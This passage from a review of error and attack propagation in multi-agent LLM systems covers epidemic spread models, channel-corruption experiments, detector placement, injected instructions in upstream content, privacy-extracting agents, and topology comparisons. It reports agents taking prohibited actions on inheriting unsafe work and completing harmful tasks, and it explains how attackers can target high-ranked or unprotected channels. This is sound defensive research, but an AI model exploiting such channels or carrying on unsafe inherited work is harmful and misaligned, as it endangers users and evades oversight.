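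The method also assumes that the graph has no loops, which rules out many real systems, including the refund service, where messages run in both directions. Narayanan and Nagaraj deal with loops by making a separate copy of each agent for each round of messages, up to a fixed limit, so five agents and ten rounds become 50 nodes. This makes the calculation possible but doesn't help the shop much. If the database agent fails, its fault can reach the supervisor in one message and the other agents in two, so the system would block the whole service.

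Loops could also be a problem for ATAG. Its published procedure for listing paths extends each path until no step follows, without checking for repeated steps, so a loop in the attack graph would keep it running forever.

The bank's data are all artificial. Narayanan and Nagaraj also simulated the change in reasoning that their monitor detected in the failed agent and all six blocked agents, so the simulation can't show whether a real failure would have reached those six.

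### Predictions against real attackers

Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on a working network with hundreds of users. The tool found that software flaws allowed access that the security policy forbade, and the administrators fixed the problem. An attack path like this is useful even if the tool has missed others, because people can check it.

Sommestad and Sandström (2015), in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, tested the opposite claim, that a machine is safe if MulVAL finds no path to it. They set up networks for eight fictitious organisations, with 199 target machines, and gave MulVAL data on software flaws from a commercial scanner. Scripts simulated office workers. Two teams of security specialists then attacked the networks for two days.

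MulVAL's predictions were poor. The attackers broke into 29% of the machines that it had classed as impossible to compromise. That was more than three times the rate for machines it had classed as possible to compromise, which implies a rate below 10% for those. Two days may have been too short to try every route, so some machines that survived may still have been vulnerable, but the time limit can't explain the break-ins that MulVAL had ruled out.

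Sommestad and Sandström mainly blame the scanner's errors and the way MulVAL interpreted the scan results, and they see little reason to doubt the logic itself. Earlier research had found that such scanners detect only about half of the flaws in a network. This is discouraging for applying the method to agents, whose weaknesses are harder to list than those of servers.

Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured all the attacks they demonstrated. But they wrote rules for those same attacks, so the result shows that the rules can describe them, not that ATAG can predict new ones. A better test would follow Sommestad and Sandström. One team would run ATAG on an unfamiliar group of agents and record which harms it classed as possible and impossible, and a second team would then attack the agents without seeing the predictions. Nobody appears to have published such a test for agents.

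## Mathematical models of how an error spreads

An attack graph can show that a fault could get from one agent to another, but not how many agents will pick it up or how soon. To estimate that, some researchers have used equations from epidemiology, with a false claim in place of the virus. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to follow one false claim through a group of agents that work in rounds.

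An agent *adopts* the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. In the refund service, the policy agent adopted the wrong delivery date when it ruled that the customer was eligible, because the ruling depended on that date. An agent that mentions a claim only to reject it has not adopted it.

### One round of spread

The model has three ingredients:

- *β*, the *transmission probability*, is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
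- *δ*, the *recovery rate*, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, for instance because it forgets the claim or checks a source.
- *A*, the *adjacency matrix*, is the interaction graph as a grid of numbers. The entry *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads the output of agent *j*, and 0 otherwise.

If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*, the probability in the next round is

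*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* *a*ᵢⱼ *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The part before the plus sign is the chance that the agent already had the claim and keeps it, and the part after it is the chance that the agent didn't have the claim and now adopts it. Each factor in the product (∏) is the chance that one sender fails to pass the claim on, so the product is the chance that they all fail. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one succeeds.

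For example, suppose *β* is 0.4, *δ* is 0.1, and an agent has a 20% chance of holding the claim. It reads two other agents, one that certainly holds the claim and one that has a 50% chance of holding it. They fail to pass it on with probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, so both fail 48% of the time. The agent's new probability is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.52, or about 60%.

The average of these probabilities over all agents is the *coverage*. Xie and colleagues call it a *false consensus* when coverage stays above a chosen level for several rounds.

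### When a small error grows

The equation becomes simpler when hardly any agent holds the claim. Nearly every agent can still adopt it, so 1 − *s*ᵢ is close to 1. Two senders will rarely infect the same agent in the same round, so the square bracket is roughly *β* times the sum of the senders' probabilities. If *s* stands for the whole list of probabilities, this leaves

*s*(*t*+1) ≈ (1 − *δ*) *s*(*t*) + *β* *A* *s*(*t*)

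In the long run, each round multiplies the probabilities by 1 − *δ* + *βρ*(*A*), where *ρ*(*A*) is the *spectral radius* of the adjacency matrix. A small error therefore grows if

*βρ*(*A*) > *δ*

The spectral radius measures how strongly a graph feeds its output back into itself. To find it, give every agent the number 1, then repeatedly replace each agent's number with the sum of the numbers of the agents it reads. The spectral radius is the factor by which the numbers eventually grow per step. With five agents:

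- In a mesh, each agent reads four others, so the numbers go 1, 4, 16 and so on. The radius is 4.
- In a two-way star, the hub's number goes 1, 4, 4, 16, 16 and each outer agent's goes 1, 1, 4, 4, 16. They quadruple every two steps, so the radius is 2.
- In a one-way chain, the first agent reads nobody, so its number drops to 0. The second agent's number follows a step later, and after five steps they are all 0. The radius is 0.

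Xie and colleagues ran each of these topologies 20 times, for five rounds. They planted a random codeword and counted an agent as infected if its output repeated the codeword exactly. They then searched for the values of *β* and *δ* that best reproduced the average coverage:

| Topology | Spectral radius | Fitted *β* | Fitted *δ* | *βρ*(*A*) | Does the condition predict growth? | Final coverage |
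|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.34 | Yes | 100% |
| Mesh | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | Yes | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | No | 92% |

The condition fails for the chain because it describes what happens if the rounds continue indefinitely. Nothing flows back along a chain, so an error can't keep growing, but a single pass is enough to reach every agent. If each of the four handovers passes the error on 96% of the time, coverage is 92% at the end. The full equation handles this case correctly, giving 93% after four steps with the fitted values and an error that certainly starts at the first agent.

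The predicted decline would come eventually, but at a recovery rate of 0.005, an agent needs about 140 rounds to have a 50% chance of dropping the claim, and the experiment ended after five rounds. A developer who relied on the condition would wrongly conclude that a chain is safe.

The close fit to the data is weak evidence for the model, because the search adjusted two numbers to match only four points on each curve. The search also gave every agent the same starting probability, although the codeword started in one place, so it couldn't test where the error would go next. *β* is supposed to describe the agents, but its fitted value ranges from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.92 in the chain. One plausible explanation is that agents in the mesh read four others at once, and repeated exposure adds less than the equation assumes.

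### An outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues tested whether agents would rely on a false claim, which is more realistic than testing whether they repeat a codeword. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source in one agent's instructions, using teams of three or four agents in six popular multi-agent frameworks. In five of the six, every agent adopted the error, even though the teams included reviewers. In the sixth, LangChain, which was set up as a chain, an average of 89% of agents adopted it.

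This probably overstates how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because agents have good reason to trust their own instructions. A bare false claim inserted into ordinary messages rather than instructions seldom survived into the final product, although it did in 47% of runs in one setting. Presenting the claim as company policy or a security matter raised the survival rate to at least 77% in every setting for five of the six frameworks. The transmission probability therefore depends heavily on the claim's wording.

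It also matters where the error starts. In two star-shaped frameworks, an error planted at the hub infected 100% of the system. An error planted at an outer agent, or *leaf*, infected 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The simplified equation correctly predicts that a hub error is worse, but it underestimates the difference. For a four-agent star, it predicts that a hub error is about 1.7 times as potent as a leaf error in early growth, whereas the measured ratios were 6.3 and 10.3. This is probably because workers follow a supervisor more readily than a supervisor accepts what a worker reports, and the equation can't represent that difference with a single *β* for every edge.

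Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time because later work builds on them. A correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 polluted rounds, one at step 4 after 2.9, and one at step 6 after 3.9. But these figures measure how much contaminated material had built up before the correction, which naturally increases with time, and not how often late corrections fail.

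### Checking claims in transit

The team's defence is a layer of software that intercepts messages between agents and splits them into individual claims. It records where each claim came from and which claims it has confirmed. The software passes on claims that follow from confirmed ones and sends back those that contradict them for rewriting. The fastest mode forwards uncertain claims with a warning, the strictest checks them all against outside evidence, and a middle mode checks only those from hubs.

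In tests on three frameworks, the fastest mode kept the planted claim out of the final product in 89% of runs and the strictest in 94%. When agents only reviewed their own messages, the claim stayed out in 32% of runs. The strictest mode used 2.7 times as much text per safely completed task as the fastest. The fastest mode fell well below its 89% average in some cases, protecting only 58% of LangGraph runs against claims framed as policy.

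Blocking a claim is much more useful than just noticing it. Without the step that quarantines claims or returns them for rewriting, the defence protected only 3% of runs, about the same as no defence. Blocking too much is also a problem. Two rival defences kept the claim out in 79% and 76% of runs but produced a usable, uninfected result in only 11% and 16%.

The fitted parameters suggest that the layer slows an error's growth but doesn't stop it. In LangGraph, the fastest mode cut *β* from 0.42 to 0.07 and final coverage from 80% to 18%. But the fitted *δ* also fell, from 0.08 to zero, so the condition still predicts growth, with a small error doubling about every six rounds. Longer tasks might therefore need stricter checks. The layer was also meant to increase recovery, but there may have been too few infected agents to measure it.

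### When extra links are worth having

Links between agents can spread errors, but agents can also use them to compare answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) model both effects in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*. In their model, a network needs enough links to make a majority vote accurate, but few enough that one infected agent infects fewer than one other on average. They call this average the *invasion factor*.

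In their worked case, 32 agents each give the right answer 65% of the time. Each agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers. An infected agent exposes each neighbour 0.12 times on average before it recovers. If a third of exposures lead to adoption, the invasion factor is 0.12 × ⅓ = 0.04 per link. Their formulas give these values:

| Links per agent | Accuracy of the vote | Invasion factor |
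|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 0 |
| 8 | 83% | 0.32 |
| 16 | 90% | 0.64 |
| 24 | 94% | 0.96 |
| 30 | 96% | 1.20 |

The first eight links add 18 percentage points of accuracy, while going from 16 to 24 links adds only four points. The invasion factor rises by the same amount with every eight links, so extra links are most worthwhile when agents have few. To reach 90% accuracy without letting errors multiply, each agent in an evenly connected network needs between 16 and 24 links. If agents adopted two-thirds of the errors they encountered, 16 links would give an invasion factor of 1.28, and no network could meet both requirements. If they adopted only a sixth, the factor would stay below 1 even in a full mesh.

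The boundary at 1 is less sharp in a small group. Niu and colleagues simulated this case and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven of the 32 agents became infected. With 16 links, which is below the boundary, 4.6% of runs were still outbreaks. With 30 links, which is above it, 19.6% were, and most errors died out.

The trade-off also depends on how much agents communicate. If each sender has a fixed message budget and divides it among its neighbours, adding links weakens each link and leaves the invasion factor unchanged. However, an agent that hears less from each neighbour may also get less useful evidence. The accuracy calculation does not include this effect.

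Niu and colleagues tested the idea on six agents running Grok 4.3. As the number of neighbours rose from 2 to 4 to 5, the average number of agents that an infected agent directly infected rose from 0.67 to 1.33 to 1.67. The setup almost guaranteed this result. Each agent's prompt included the reliability of its own source and of the false report, and the model always followed the more reliable one. A third of the agents had a source less reliable than the false report, so a third of the exposed neighbours adopted the false report at every density.

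The accuracy figures are probably too high for agents that share a model, because they are calculated as if each agent's mistakes were independent. The contagion models may overstate how easily errors spread, since some experiments have found that denser networks resist corruption better.

### Neighbours who don't share a claim

In the spread equation, only neighbours who hold the claim matter, so an agent that reads two believers faces the same risk whether it reads two agents in total or ten. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, found that this is wrong for agents deciding whether to share a political post. When the post said that everybody should have the right to own a gun, an agent shared it 82% of the time if one of its three contacts had shared it, but at most 1% of the time if two of its ten contacts had. The agents evidently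 also took into account the contacts who had not shared it.

The chance of sharing also depended on the post. None of the other three posts had more than a 23% chance of being shared when one of three contacts had shared it. The agents ran on a small model and were instructed to maximise engagement, so these percentages may not apply to agents that check refunds.

In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) used a more neutral claim, a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. They told an agent how many of its ten peers had accepted the forecast. The first few endorsements had little effect, but further ones raised the chance of adoption steeply. In the spread equation, by contrast, the first exposure always adds the most. A plausible forecast needed about three endorsements when the peers were experts but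 more than nine when they were unreliable.

They also measured how readily agents give up a claim, which is better evidence that late correction is difficult than a count of polluted rounds. In simulations with 30 agents, a few permanent believers could push the group to full agreement, and the agreement lasted after the researchers gradually removed this pressure. The effect was strongest for the least plausible forecasts, which were hard to establish and then hard to dislodge.

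Agents also differ in how many others they infect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports a simulation in which 43% of the agents that caught the infection early enough to pass it on did not do so, while the top 20% caused 62% of onward infections. Chance would produce some of this inequality, since 37% of agents would infect nobody if infections were random and each agent caused one on average. But the three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 agents, which is hard to explain by chance. An average *β* could therefore hide the few agents most worth checking.

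### New mistakes and unknown links

Xie and colleagues follow one claim that exists from the start, but agents also make new mistakes as they work. Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, gave a small model a 12-step calculation in which each step depended on the last. The chain ranked as the most stable of the three topologies on a related spectral measure, yet its total error was about 1.7 times that of the star or mesh. Each agent in the chain added a small error and passed the result on, whereas the star and mesh combined four agents' answers at every step. One model and three topologies are too few to establish a general ranking, but the result is another reason not to treat a spectral radius of zero as safe.

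The adjacency matrix can also be wrong. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined how developers deploy public tests of agents and found possible communication paths between runs that were supposed to be separate. In one common setup, they confirmed that information could pass between two runs. A matrix based on the intended design would have a 0 for that pair instead of a 1.

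*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) lets the influence between agents change from round to round. This suits systems that choose the next speaker as they run, but it doesn't help when nobody knows that a link between two agents exists.

Wu and colleagues also found that agents that rarely start something harmful may readily continue it. The agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of cases on normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases when they inherited another agent's unsafe work in progress. Tests on normal tasks are therefore a poor guide to *β*. The researchers supplied the unsafe work themselves and did not observe a chain of infections.

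### Predicting spread from single agents

Xie and colleagues describe their growth condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. A more demanding approach is to measure how single agents respond and use this to predict what a group will do before running it. Baumann and Starnini did this with networks of 1,000 agents. Their predictions closely matched the full simulations when they recorded both how many contacts an agent had and how many of those contacts had shared the post. When they averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts, the predictions were often badly wrong, especially in networks with large hubs.

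Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, apply a similar idea to teams of agents that answer questions. They run each team with and without a planted error, and measure how much the difference in each agent's input changes its output. They then combine these responses along each path to the final answer and add up the results. The sum needs no growth condition because the work has a finite number of steps, which makes the number of terms finite too.

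The method works on the chain, where the spectral radius failed. With a transmission probability of 0.92 and one attempt per handover, an error at the first of five agents spreads to an average of about 3.3 of the other four (0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴).

Yu and colleagues ranked different setups by how strongly they predicted each would respond to errors. On questions they had not used for fitting, this ranking had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, varying from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subjects. Among methods that map the planted error directly to the final answer, the best averaged only 0.47. The predicted ranking was more reliable than the predicted size of the effect.

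Their measurements also suggest that one infected agent is often less dangerous than the six-framework test implies. A factual error given to one agent lowered the accuracy of final answers by only about 2–4 percentage points on average across six kinds of team, compared with 16–27 points when the same kind of error was in material that all the agents received.

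## Experiments on network shape and critical channels

A developer who can predict how far an error will travel still needs to know which connections to guard. To study this, Li and colleagues in *MESA* corrupted one *channel* at a time, meaning one directed edge of the interaction graph. They ran each task normally, then ran it again while a language model replaced every message on the chosen channel with something relevant but false. The receiver and all later agents worked as usual, so they could ignore the false information, correct it or build on it. An attack succeeded if a right answer became wrong.

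The team did this with five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in about 240,000 runs. They used eight topologies: a chain, a ring, a hub, a mesh, a hierarchy, a hybrid and two random graphs. There were three kinds of task:

- **Refunds:** the customer service department from earlier handled 20 cases, with each agent holding information that the others lacked.
- **Programming:** five agents with different jobs, such as coder and tester, solved 50 problems. They all had the same specification.
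- **Debate:** identical agents discussed 75 questions in mathematics and common sense. They all saw the question.

In the refund task, an attack on one channel succeeded about 35% of the time on average in the chain but 10% in the mesh. In the debates, attacks succeeded 7% of the time on average in the most vulnerable topology.

Some channels also mattered much more than others. In the refund task, the top 20% of channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks. This figure probably overstates the concentration a little, because Li and colleagues ranked the channels by their measured results. With at most 20 cases per channel for each model and topology, some channels will have reached the top by luck.

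### Ranking channels without attacking them

A developer would like to find the important channels before anyone attacks them. Li and colleagues rank channels by combining six features of the graph with two tests of the running system.

The best known of the graph features is *edge betweenness*, which measures how much traffic would pass through a channel if every message took the shortest path. For each pair of sender and receiver, it takes the fraction of their shortest paths that use the channel, and then adds up these fractions:

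betweenness(*e*) = Σ (shortest paths from *u* to *v* that use *e*) / (all shortest paths from *u* to *v*)

In a five-agent chain, the first channel carries everything the first agent sends to the other four, so it scores 4. The second carries what the first two agents send to the last three, so it scores 6. The third and fourth channels score 6 and 4.

Other graph features are whether a channel has a short alternative route, whether it has any alternative route, and how many connections its sender and receiver have. Li and colleagues treat more connections as a sign of safety, because a well-connected agent has more chances to compare the messages it receives.

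These features can't distinguish between the refund service's channels when a supervisor is the hub. All eight channels have a betweenness of 4, and none has an alternative route. A channel into the supervisor has a poorly connected sender and a well-connected receiver, while a channel out of the supervisor has the reverse, so those two features cancel out. If all eight channels are in use, they get the same graph score. Yet in the headphones case, the database agent's report of the delivery date decided the outcome, while the supervisor had little use for anything the transaction agent might have told it.

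The two tests, or *probes*, can break such ties. One removes a channel and measures how much accuracy falls on ordinary tasks. The other keeps the channel but replaces its messages with filler that contains no information. Neither requires an attack. A channel's final score is the unweighted average of its ranks on all eight measures. Li and colleagues ran the probes on half of the refund cases, tested the ranking against attacks on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

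The table gives the share of successful attacks that entered through the chosen channels, for three models and five topologies:

| How the developer chooses channels | 10% of channels | 20% of channels |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15.5% | 22.0% |
| By graph features alone | 16.9% | 24.9% |
| By the full ranking | 33.9% | 42.9% |

Random choice does better than 10% in the first column because the graphs are small and the budget is rounded up to a whole channel. A chain has only four channels, so one channel is 25% of the total. In four of the five topologies, the 10% budget means a single channel. Choosing that channel with perfect hindsight would have covered 39.6% of successful attacks, so the full ranking came quite close to the best possible result.

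The graph features alone barely beat chance. A wiring diagram is therefore little help in choosing which channels to guard without knowing which messages the work relies on. Li and colleagues also tried learning the best weight for each measure from attack results. On a scale that summarises coverage across all budgets, the learned weights scored 0.641 with the two probes alone, 0.473 with the graph features alone and 0.630 with all the measures, so the probes evidently accounted for most of the performance.

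Other attempts to judge safety from the network diagram have had mixed results. Besides the spectral measure that gave the wrong result for the chain, Parks and Alharthi tested one that ranked their three topologies in the correct order of robustness. However, a random ranking of three topologies has a one-in-six chance of being correct.

The full ranking is less useful when agents share information. In the programming task, it covered only 1.2 percentage points more of the successful attacks than random choice did, because an agent that received a false message could check it against the specification. Li and colleagues also found it of little use for the two random graphs, where messages had many alternative routes.

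### Guarding a fifth of the channels

To see whether the ranking would help in practice, the team put a detector on selected channels in the refund service. The detector checks whether a message contradicts the receiver's other evidence. If it does, the system replaces the message with a neutral placeholder and reruns the rest of the task.

| Channels with a detector | Attacks prevented | Accuracy when nobody attacks |
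|---|---|---|
| 20%, at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 20%, by the ranking | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| 40%, by the ranking | 33.1% | 92.0% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Guarding the top fifth of channels was nearly as effective as guarding all of them, with less than a quarter as many checks. But two-thirds of attacks got past the detector even when it was on every channel, so a better detector would help more than a better ranking. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 21% to 44% for ranked placement and 0% to 29% for random placement.

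The loss of accuracy comes from false alarms. The detector wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless messages under either placement, but a false alarm does more damage on a channel that the work relies on. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Suppose attackers would succeed on 100 of every 10,000 tasks. Compared with random placement, ranked placement would stop about 18 more of these attacks but get about 400 more of the other tasks wrong. It would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did at least 22 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake. That could easily be true of bank transfers, but probably not of refunds on headphones.

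An attacker could use the same ranking to choose targets. When Li and colleagues corrupted two channels at once, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with the two highest-ranked channels, 35% with two random ones and 26% with the two lowest-ranked. The advantage disappeared when they corrupted five channels, partly because some graphs had no more than five.

Hiding the channel ranking would help, but hiding which channels are protected matters more. In one test, an attacker could corrupt three channels and the defender could protect two. When the defender always protected the top two, an attacker who knew only the ranking succeeded 9.2% of the time. An attacker who also knew which channels were protected attacked the next three in the ranking and succeeded 58.3% of the time. When the defender instead picked two of the top four channels at random before each run, the second attacker's success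 rate fell to 47.8%, but the first attacker's rose to 12.8%.

Most outsiders couldn't reach the most dangerous channels, which came from internal agents such as the supervisor. Attacks on these channels succeeded about 70% of the time in the ring, but an attacker would have to intercept messages or take over an agent to corrupt one. Channels from the customer-facing and database agents are easier to influence, and attacks on them succeeded 5–18% of the time. When Li and colleagues limited the attacker to channels that an outsider might realistically reach, the success rate fell to 5% in the chain and 4% in the mesh. The large gap between those two topologies without this limit therefore matters mainly for insider attacks and for faults that arise inside the system.

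### Experiments in which dense networks did worse

*MESA* seems to suggest that developers should add connections, but an earlier paper, *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), concluded that less connected networks are safer. In its experiment, one of six agents gave wrong answers and argued for them in each of ten rounds. On 153 factual statements, the average accuracy of the other five agents fell from 93% to 84% in a chain, from 94% to 80% in a full mesh and from 95% to 67% in a star.

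Their own results on mathematics problems didn't fit this conclusion, because the full mesh had the highest accuracy, although only three percentage points separated the best topology from the worst. Yu and colleagues also tested a standard measure of how efficiently a graph carries information. Higher efficiency went with better results on mathematics problems but worse ones on common-sense questions, which is another reason not to judge safety from the diagram alone.

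Later work on the spread of errors mostly supports the warning about dense networks. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, errors reached slightly more agents in the star and mesh networks than in the chain. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* reports that false claims spread least in rings, more in full meshes and most in networks dominated by a few hubs.

Dense networks can also leak more private information. In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave one agent an invented document with private details, such as a child's date of birth. A second agent, the attacker, tried to learn these details while the group worked on a related question for up to ten rounds. They compared six topologies, using groups of four to six agents and four models. With six agents running on Llama 3.1 70B, the attacker recovered 25% of the details in a full mesh and 13% in a chain. With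 DeepSeek-V3.1, the figures were 19% and 11%.

The distance between the two agents explains much of this difference. In the Llama chain, an attacker next to the agent with the document recovered 22–28% of the details, about the same as in the full mesh, where every agent is a neighbour. An attacker at the opposite end of the chain recovered only about 1%. Most leaks happened in the first two or three rounds, so ending a conversation early would give little protection. Dates and places leaked most often, while identity and card numbers almost never did.

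### Experiments in which sparse networks did worse

The results in *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) were closer to those in *MESA*. Groups of five agents predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would return to hospital. The researchers replaced an agent's answer once, using "true" for every man or "false" for every woman and adding a sexist justification. They compared later decisions with those from a run without the replacement.

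Decisions changed the most in chains and cycles. With one of the Gemma models, replacing the first agent's answer in the chain changed 17% of later decisions, and replacing the answer just before the final agent changed 30%. Replacing the answers of up to three agents had little effect in a full mesh or in a *partial mesh*, where each agent hears from three of the other four. Even when four of the five agents' answers were replaced, the most susceptible model changed only 12% of its decisions in the full mesh and 10% in the partial one.

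Changed decisions didn't always follow the bias. Some models adopted it, while one Gemma model moved against it in chains and cycles. A test that measures only the fairness gap between men and women can miss this instability. In one chain, the replacement changed up to 20% of final decisions but left the gap almost unchanged, because the changes offset each other.

The networks differed in more than topology. The two meshes decided by majority vote, while one agent made the final decision in the chain, cycle and star. A chain that ended in a vote might have done better. Agents in the meshes also made their own decisions before hearing from anyone, whereas most agents in a chain read another agent's answer first.

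The safest and riskiest topologies change again when the attack comes through outside content. In *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) placed malicious instructions in material that one agent would read, and checked whether another agent carried them out. They tested three frameworks, five topologies and three models. Averaged over all tests, the attack succeeded 64% of the time in stars, 61% in trees, 57% in rings, 54% in chains and 51% in meshes. Success rates varied slightly more between models, from 50% for GPT-4o to 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

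The user can also be the attacker. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked groups of agents to carry out harmful tasks and recorded how often they completed them. With GPT-4o, agents in a star completed 31% of the harmful browser tasks, against 16% in a chain and 7% in a mesh. For writing code, the chain was riskiest, at 43%, and the star was safest, at 18%. A single agent completed about 10% of the harmful tasks in both settings.

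These experiments measured different things:

| Experiment | Source of the fault | What counts as failure | Worst topology | Best topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, refunds | One corrupted channel | Wrong final decision | Chain | Mesh |
| Chataigner and colleagues | An answer replaced once | Changed decisions | Chain and cycle | Full and partial mesh |
| Liu and colleagues, two leakiest models | An agent that seeks secrets | Secrets recovered | Full mesh | Chain or tree |
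| Yu and colleagues, facts | An agent that misleads every round | Lower accuracy of the other agents | Star | Chain |
| Liang and colleagues | Malicious outside content | Harmful action | Star | Mesh |
| Hagag and colleagues, browser | The user | Harmful task completed | Star | Mesh |
| Hagag and colleagues, code | The user | Harmful task completed | Chain | Star |

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of failure. Suppose an agent receives one message from each of five others, and each message independently has a 20% chance of being harmful. There is a 67% chance that at least one message is harmful, which is all it takes to leak a secret, but only a 6% chance that at least three are, the number needed to swing a majority. With a single sender, both figures would be 20%. Extra connections can therefore make leaks more likely and wrong decisions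 less likely in the same system.

Chataigner and colleagues observed part of this effect. When they replaced four agents' answers in a partial mesh, 10% of later decisions changed but only 5% of final ones did, because the vote cancelled some of the changes. Counting affected agents would have made this network look twice as bad as counting wrong outcomes. Voting would help less if the agents tended to make the same mistakes, as agents that share a model often do.

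The size and position of the fault matter too. Li and colleagues corrupted one channel, which is a quarter of the channels in their chain but a twentieth of those in their mesh. If someone corrupts one of the database agent's four channels in a mesh, the other three still carry the true date, but if the order table itself is wrong, all four carry the same false date and comparing them won't help. The 10% figure for the mesh is therefore weak evidence of how well it would cope with the clerk's typing error.

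Yu and colleagues corrupted a whole agent instead, and its position seems to have differed between topologies. By their count, the attacker could affect half of the shortest paths in the star but only a sixth of those in the chain, which fits an attacker at the hub of the star and at the far end of the chain. Some of the chain's apparent safety may therefore come from the attacker's position. In the bias experiment on the star, the position of the agents whose answers were replaced mattered more than their number. Replacing the central agent's answer changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions in the most susceptible model, while replacing the answers of one to three outer agents had almost no effect on the central agent.

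Persistence explains some of the remaining difference. In Yu and colleagues' factual task, the full mesh was less than one percentage point behind the chain after three turns and almost four points behind after ten. In the bias experiment, the false answer appeared only once, and its effect on the agents whose answers had been replaced faded in the next round. But persistence can't explain all of the difference, because Li and colleagues corrupted every message on their chosen channel and the mesh still did well.

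Li and colleagues put more weight on whether agents share information. This fits their results, with high success rates for the refund task and low ones for debate. It fits the bias experiment less well, because all five agents had the person's full profile and the chain was still easy to mislead. How easily agents are misled may depend on whether they can check a claim, and having the same information is only part of that. An agent can redo a calculation but can't work out from a profile whether someone will reoffend. This would also fit Yu and colleagues' results, in which the full mesh beat the chain in mathematics but not on facts that the model either knew or didn't.

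Hagag and colleagues offer a similar explanation for harmful requests. In their mesh, every agent sees the whole task and can refuse it, while agents in the star receive small instructions that look harmless. This explanation is plausible, but another of their tests counts against it. When they let every agent in the browser star see the full record of what the group had done, harmful completions rose slightly, from 31% to 33%.

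The choice of topology can matter less with stronger models, because it has little effect if agents rarely pass on faults. GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and none of the harmful coding tasks, however Hagag and colleagues divided up the work. In the privacy experiment, GPT-4o leaked only about 1–5% of the details in any topology. With GPT-4o mini, the full mesh was no longer consistently the worst.

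General ability doesn't guarantee this resistance, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most vulnerable of the three models in Liang and colleagues' tests, perhaps because it was better at following instructions, including the attacker's. In the bias experiment, the larger Gemma model was more easily disturbed than the smaller one in several settings. Developers should therefore test a model against the particular fault they are concerned about.

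Because reducing one risk can increase another, the best design may use different connections for different information. In the refund service, the transaction agent could look up the delivery date itself instead of relying on the supervisor's approval, ideally from the courier rather than from the same order table. This would add a check on the decision. The transaction agent doesn't need the customer's full purchase history, so the database agent shouldn't send it. Leaving it out keeps private information further from an attacker.

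### Small teams and fixed graphs

All these comparisons used small groups, and Li and colleagues' largest graphs had seven agents. Their ranking and detector results also come from small models. One of these, Llama 3.1 8B, got only 40% of the refund cases right in the hierarchy without an attack. That left eight correct answers that an attack could make wrong, so one case could change a channel's success rate by 12.5 percentage points.

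Larger groups sometimes behaved differently. Adding honest agents to Yu and colleagues' tree at first raised the group's accuracy on facts from 78% to 84%, but adding more lowered it to 83%. In their star, adding honest agents eventually lowered accuracy. In the privacy experiment, leakage in the ring of Llama agents fell from 24% with four agents to 17% with six, probably because the average distance between agents grew.

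Ranking channels would also take many more runs in a larger system. Testing each of the eight channels in the refund service with two probes on 20 cases takes 320 runs. A full mesh of 100 agents has 9,900 channels, so the same procedure would take 396,000 runs, more than Li and colleagues used for their whole study. A developer could group similar channels and test a few from each group, but might miss an unusually important one.

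The ranking only works for channels that last long enough to test. Li and colleagues moved their refund service to the LangGraph framework, and the ranking still closely matched the measured danger in the five topologies they compared. But the connections between agents were the same on every run. If the shop's agent finds a new courier's agent through A2A, no earlier probe will have tested the channel between them. Li and colleagues suggest scoring reusable types of route, or updating the scores as the system runs, but they haven't tested either approach.

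## Measurements of agent ecosystems in use

The experiments on network shape used graphs that researchers had designed. Other researchers have studied what agents connect to outside the laboratory by automatically collecting data from code repositories, live servers and a social network for agents.

### Tools that read and tools that act

Agents affect the outside world mainly through tools, so counting the available tools gives a rough idea of what agents could do. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted 177,436 public tools on 19,388 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Developers created these servers between November 2024 and February 2026.

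Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. After removing duplicates and projects that no GitHub user had bookmarked, Stein had a language model check that each remaining entry was an MCP server. The model also sorted the servers' tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen experts each classified 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

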